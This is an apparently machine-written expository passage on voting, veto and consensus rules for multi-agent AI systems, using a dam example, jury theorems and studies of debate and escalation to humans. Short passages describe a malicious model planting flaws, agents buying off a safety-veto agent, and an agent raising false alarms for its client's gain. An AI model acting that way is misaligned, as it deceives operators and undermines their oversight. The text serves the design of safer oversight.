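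The algorithm's main weakness is that even honest models may assign very different probabilities to the same long text, and it then almost always abstains. It works better for short or tightly specified answers. It also tends to reject a good output that only one model would have produced. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. If E is the only agent that would recommend opening the emergency gates, the algorithm tends to reject that recommendation just as it would a planted flaw.

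*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains. If every attempt fails, it releases one of the rejected outputs. In the software example, all five attempts come from model 3 about once in 243 runs. The original algorithm then abstains, while the new one releases the flawed program. The new version's limit on risk includes an extra term for such cases. This term is small only if the safe models' probabilities overlap enough for most runs to succeed before the fallback, which is often not the case for long texts.

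### When doing nothing is the danger

Kalai and colleagues count abstention as safe. That is reasonable for a program nobody has installed yet, but agents running a dam can't abstain, because releasing no water is still a choice about how much to release.

If every agent can veto a change to the release, the result depends on where the release starts, as it did with the Nash product. If it starts at 10, all five agents would accept an increase to 20, but if it starts at 75, they cannot agree on any change.

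The consequences are worse if E has seen a crack. Suppose the emergency gates stay shut until all five agents vote to open them. As before, the four that haven't looked will usually vote no, so the gates stay shut despite E's warning. If the gates instead open unless all five vote that the dam is safe, E's vote alone is enough to open them. Both rules require unanimity, but the first risks missing a failure and the second risks a false alarm, so whoever sets the default chooses between those risks.

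John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) gives a general account of committees like this. One member wants pepperoni on a pizza, the other wants mushrooms, and any change needs both votes, so the committee keeps whichever topping it has. No utility function over toppings describes this behaviour, because the committee prefers the topping it already has rather than being indifferent between the two. Nobody can exploit the committee through a circle of trades, since it never accepts a trade that makes a member worse off.

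Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. Each member has its own utility function, and the committee accepts a change only if no member loses by it. He suggests that markets behave this way, and perhaps human minds too.

He later changed his mind about whether such a committee wastes opportunities. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John and David can exchange their pizza only when both approve. They value three of the toppings as follows.

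| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom. But John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose each man's first choice is worth 3 to him, his second 2 and his third 1. Half the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With vetoes, they keep what they have, which is worth 1.5 to John and 2 to David on average. If each gives up his veto over the change he dislikes, the averages rise to 2 and 2.5.

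If one kind of offer is much more common than the other, this deal may hurt one of them, so the contract may need to be random. If offers of pepperoni are three times as common as offers of anchovy, David can agree to a one-in-three chance of losing his veto while John gives his up for certain. They then get anchovy as often as before but pepperoni instead of mushroom, and both gain. The post concludes that members of such a committee have a reason to trade away their vetoes until the group behaves like a single utility maximiser.

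This requires strong assumptions: the members must expect the same offers, and they must keep the contract even after it goes against them. Both kinds of change must also remain possible, which rules out many irreversible decisions. Members who look ahead may not need a contract at all. John could accept anchovy because he knows that an offer of pepperoni comes next. Members who plan this way can avoid the waste without merging into a single maximiser.

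The argument still matters for anyone who relies on a veto for safety. If a designer lets one agent block dangerous actions, and that agent also has other goals, the other agents can offer it something in return for not using its veto.

### Why unanimous juries can convict the innocent

Requiring unanimity can also lead people to vote against their own evidence. A juror whose evidence points to innocence may reason that her vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. If the others are voting on their own evidence, they must all have seen signs of guilt, which together outweigh her doubts, so she votes to convict. If several jurors reason like this, a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than it seems. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that unanimity can then lead to high rates of both wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal.

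Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely, and that each of *n* jurors privately sees a clue that is right with probability *p*. They want to convict if guilt is more likely than not. In equilibrium, jurors whose clue suggests guilt always vote to convict, and those whose clue suggests innocence do so with probability *σ*. The value of *σ* must leave a juror with an innocent clue undecided if all the others vote to convict:

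((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((*p* + (1 − *p*)*σ*)/((1 − *p*) + *pσ*))ⁿ⁻¹ = 1.

For five jurors with clues that are right 80 per cent of the time, *σ* is about 0.56.

| Rule | Convicts an innocent defendant | Acquits a guilty defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, all jurors follow their clues | 0.03% | 67% |
| Unanimity, jurors vote strategically | 11% | 37% |
| Majority | 6% | 6% |

In this case, majority rule gives jurors no reason to vote against their clues, and it convicts fewer innocent defendants and acquits fewer guilty ones than strategic voting under unanimity. With 12 strategic jurors, unanimity convicts an innocent defendant about 14 per cent of the time, and this rate rises towards 16 per cent as the jury grows. Under majority rule, both error rates fall towards zero as the jury grows.

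If 12 jurors apply a stricter standard of proof and want to convict only when they are at least 90 per cent sure, a unanimity rule leads them to convict an innocent defendant less than 1 per cent of the time but to acquit a guilty one about 65 per cent of the time.

Coughlan, in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replies that real jurors can talk to one another and that a case can end in a mistrial. This is a good objection when jurors share a goal, because they can tell each other their clues and vote on the combined evidence. It is less convincing when they want different verdicts, because a juror may hide a clue that would help the other side. Chen (2002) reports in *Judging the Jury Vote* that Feddersen has said unanimity seems to encourage discussion less than people have thought.

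*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested the theory on groups of three and six people. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information favoured acquittal, roughly as the theory predicts. The groups' decisions fitted the theory less well, so the experiment gives weaker support to the theory's predictions of how often juries reach the wrong verdict.

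A unanimous verdict can also signal a problem with the voters. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, is said to have acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. *When Consensus Acquits* explains this rule as a defence against capture, in which someone gains control of the judges. A captured court is hardest to tell from an honest one when all the votes agree, whereas a dissenting vote suggests that nobody controls the whole court.

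The same reasoning applies to agents that share a fault. Suppose that one dam in 100 is about to fail and that five agents inspect the same dam. Each independently detects 90 per cent of coming failures and raises a false alarm at 2 per cent of sound dams. There is also a 1 per cent chance of a shared fault that makes all five raise the alarm whatever they see. If four agents raise the alarm and one doesn't, the risk of failure is over 99.9 per cent. If all five do, the risk is only about 38 per cent, because a shared fault is then the more likely explanation. That may still justify opening the gates, but an independent check would be much more useful than in the first case. If the agents debate until they agree, the operators can no longer use dissent to tell the two cases apart.

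### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Agents can vote the same way honestly and still have no good common reason to act. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), use the duel mentioned earlier, which either man could call off. Suppose winning is worth 1 to each man, losing is worth −5 and not fighting is worth 0. If each thinks he has a 90 per cent chance of winning, each expects

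0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4,

so both choose to fight. But a man should fight only if his chance of winning is more than five in six, and this can't be true of both. Whatever the real odds are, their combined gain is 1 − 5 = −4.

Mongin (2016), written in 1997, calls this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". Gilboa and colleagues deal with it by restricting the Pareto principle, one of Arrow's conditions, to choices that involve only beliefs the members share. The group can then use a weighted sum of the members' utilities and a weighted average of their probabilities. In the duel, each man's chance of winning is 0.9 according to him and 0.1 according to his opponent, which average 0.5. At those odds each man's expected loss from fighting is 2, so the group would call off the duel even though both men want it.

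*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test that allows more agreements. The members must want the deal and also be able to justify it by some single set of probabilities. The duel fails this test. A trade of water for money between two clients passes, because they value water differently and neither has to be wrong. Different goals are therefore a sound basis for a deal, but when the members disagree about facts, one of them may be mistaken.

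A system that records only "yes" votes cannot apply either test. It would also need to know what each agent expects to happen.

### Defining alignment as consensus

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One proposal, recursive alignment, would have an AI system align itself with the process of reconciling everybody's goals, without taking a side. Supporters argue that such systems would check each other's behaviour, share resources with trustworthy peers and together resist any system that tried to dominate. Power would have to stay spread out, so that a majority could prevent domination but could not impose its own will.

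The proposal is attractive because a system that perfectly obeys one party can still help that party fight another. But it doesn't specify whose goals count. Human wishes make up a tiny part of the total if every living thing has a say, and if only those with bargaining power do, the consensus can exclude everyone else. The proposal also doesn't specify how the system would find the consensus, and different rules can give different answers even with five clients and one dam. If each party can block a change, the existing distribution of power becomes the default, however unfair it is.

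Agreement also takes communication. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much. In his model, *N* agents, human or artificial, exchange messages about *M* objectives. They agree when, with high probability, any two agents' expected scores on each objective differ by no more than *ε*. He proves that in the worst case they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

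*MN*² log(1/*ε*).

This holds even if the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and never lie. Doubling the number of objectives (*M*) doubles the communication required, and doubling the number of agents (*N*) quadruples it. For one broad class of protocols, the bound is *MN*²[*Dν* + log(1/*ε*)], where *D* is the number of possible states of the world and *ν* measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. The communication required by these protocols therefore becomes enormous when there are very many possible states.

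Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and that people should agree on a small set of objectives and focus oversight on the situations where mistakes are most dangerous. He also shows that agents with limited computing power, which learn about each other by sampling, can need a huge number of samples to cover rare events like E's crack.

The basic bound grows with *N*², where *N* is the number of agents. Going from five agents to 50 multiplies it by 100, which computers can easily handle. It becomes a serious obstacle to consensus among eight billion people, for whom *N*² is about 6 × 10¹⁹. The model measures agreement on expected scores for given objectives, so even unlimited communication might not settle a conflict of goals.

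### Habermas and Rescher

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gives the best-known philosophical case for consensus. He holds that a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a rational discussion. In such a discussion, anyone may take part, question any claim and express any need, and participants may yield only to the better argument. On this view, consensus matters because it shows that a norm can be justified to each person who must live under it.

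This standard demands much more than matching statements. An agent that changes its answer because it is outnumbered, or because the talks will otherwise fail, has not agreed in Habermas's sense. Habermas separates consensus from compromise, which the parties may accept for different reasons. He thinks fair bargaining is appropriate when no solution serves an interest they all share. He also accepts majority decisions when time runs out, provided the minority can reopen the argument later.

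The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued against the ideal of consensus in *Pluralism: Against the Demand for Consensus* (1993). People have different experiences and therefore different evidence, so they can disagree without anyone being irrational. The demand for agreement can push them towards the blandest position or reward whoever applies the most pressure. He thought a society could work well on acquiescence instead, where people who still think a decision is wrong go along with it because resisting would be worse.

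Rescher's position fits the dam case better when the clients want different things. E's client can accept the median because the procedure is tolerable, without pretending to want 30. But a client may acquiesce only because it has no alternative, and a client with no power has to accept almost anything. It is therefore still worth asking after the vote, as Habermas would, whether the decision could be justified to that client. When the disagreement is about facts, both views support keeping the objection on record. Rescher sees dissent as a normal result of different evidence, and Habermas needs it for the argument to continue.

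### Sending unclear cases to a human

*From Debate to Decision* describes a system that lets a group of agents act only when it has ruled out every answer but one. Three language models debate a multiple-choice question, and each assigns a probability to every option. The system averages these probabilities and keeps every answer above a cutoff. It acts if one answer remains, sends the remaining answers to a human if there are several, and has a human review the whole question if there are none.

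The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for building sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. The researchers run the debate on questions with known answers and set the cutoff so that about 95 per cent of the right answers lie above it. If new questions resemble these, the set of answers above the cutoff will contain the right one at least 95 per cent of the time on average.

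On physics questions, the cutoff after the last round was 2.7 per cent. If the averages for the leading answers were 97, 2 and 1 per cent, the system would act on the first answer. If they were 90, 6 and 4 per cent, it would send all three to a human.

The researchers tested this on 4,158 difficult questions in eight subjects. After the debate, the agents all agreed on a wrong answer to 586 of them. The system flagged 81.9 per cent of these wrong answers, but also 31.9 per cent of the 3,434 correct unanimous answers. About 15 per cent of all the unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 4 per cent of those the system did not flag. Humans had to review the flagged answers, which made up almost two-fifths of the unanimous ones.

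The results varied by subject. In law, the system flagged 97.5 per cent of wrong consensuses and 95.9 per cent of correct ones, so it left nearly everything to humans. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4 per cent of the wrong ones. A simple rule that acted only when the top answer had an average probability of at least 95 per cent did about as well overall, but the conformal method adds the guarantee and a list of plausible answers for the human to check.

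The guarantee holds on average across questions, after a round chosen in advance. It doesn't mean that a single remaining answer is right 95 per cent of the time, and it no longer holds if the system stops as soon as one answer remains. It also applies only to questions with right answers, and the clients' wishes have none. Sending a case to a human has the same effect as doing nothing unless the human can respond in time.

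### Letting a minority overturn a majority

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to decide when a lone dissenter is right. Three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions, first separately and then over two rounds of debate. They ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of these, about a quarter.

The program is a set of decision trees that scores each split among the agents using 22 features of the debate. These include how often agents changed position, whether the minority brought in new arguments and how much the other agents endorsed each side's reasoning. Eight come from another language model, GPT-4o, which assesses the arguments without knowing the answer. The program reverses the majority's decision if the estimated chance that the minority is right exceeds a threshold. The table compares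 the program with two alternatives.

| Who decides | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o reading the debate | 70 | 94 | 42.7% |
| Always the minority | 175 | 511 | 25.5% |

GPT-4o rescued more correct minorities than Minority Sentinel but did more harm than good. He et al. attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debating models. Minority Sentinel raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, but its caution left 136 of the 175 correct minorities outvoted.

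The real benefit may be smaller, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each of the six question sets using the same predictions they reported. With one threshold for all six, the gain was about 1.1 points. The program was most reliable in mathematics, where all 11 of its reversals were correct, perhaps because a dissenter can point to a specific error in a calculation.

The method can't help once the dissenter has switched to the majority's answer during debate. Like the conformal method, it works only for questions with right answers.

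### Recording dissent and acting on alarms

The simplest alternative is to let the group act by its usual rule while each dissenting agent records its position and reasons. This takes little effort and shows the operators which decisions to check, but a record prevents harm only if somebody reads it in time. For serious dangers, the group can also act whenever the number of alarms reaches a set threshold, even if the majority disagrees.

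Suppose all five agents inspect the dam, with the same individual error rates as before but no shared fault. The number of alarms required for the group to act determines which kind of error it is more likely to make.

| Alarms needed to open the gates | False alarm at a sound dam | Missed failure |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| Two | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| Three | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| Five | Almost never | 41% |

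If all five agents must agree before they act, they miss two failures in five, even though each alone would miss only one in ten. But the best number of alarms to require isn't always one. If one dam in 100 is about to fail, requiring three is best when a missed failure is less than about 46 times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring two is best from there up to about 20,000 times, and requiring one is best above that.

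These figures apply only if every agent has inspected the dam. If only E has, a rule that requires two alarms would block action on E's alarm, just as a majority vote would. The group should therefore count alarms only among the agents that were in a position to see the danger.

Conflicting goals make a low threshold risky, because E could raise a false alarm to get its client more water. The operators can reduce this incentive by responding to a lone alarm with an immediate inspection instead of a release of 80. An inspection gives E's client no extra water and produces evidence that the other agents can check. But a failure could occur during the inspection, so if the danger is urgent, the group may have to lower the water first and investigate afterwards. If the inspectors find nothing, E's claim to 80 may still be legitimate, and the clients can settle it by bargaining, a proportional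 rule or a lottery.
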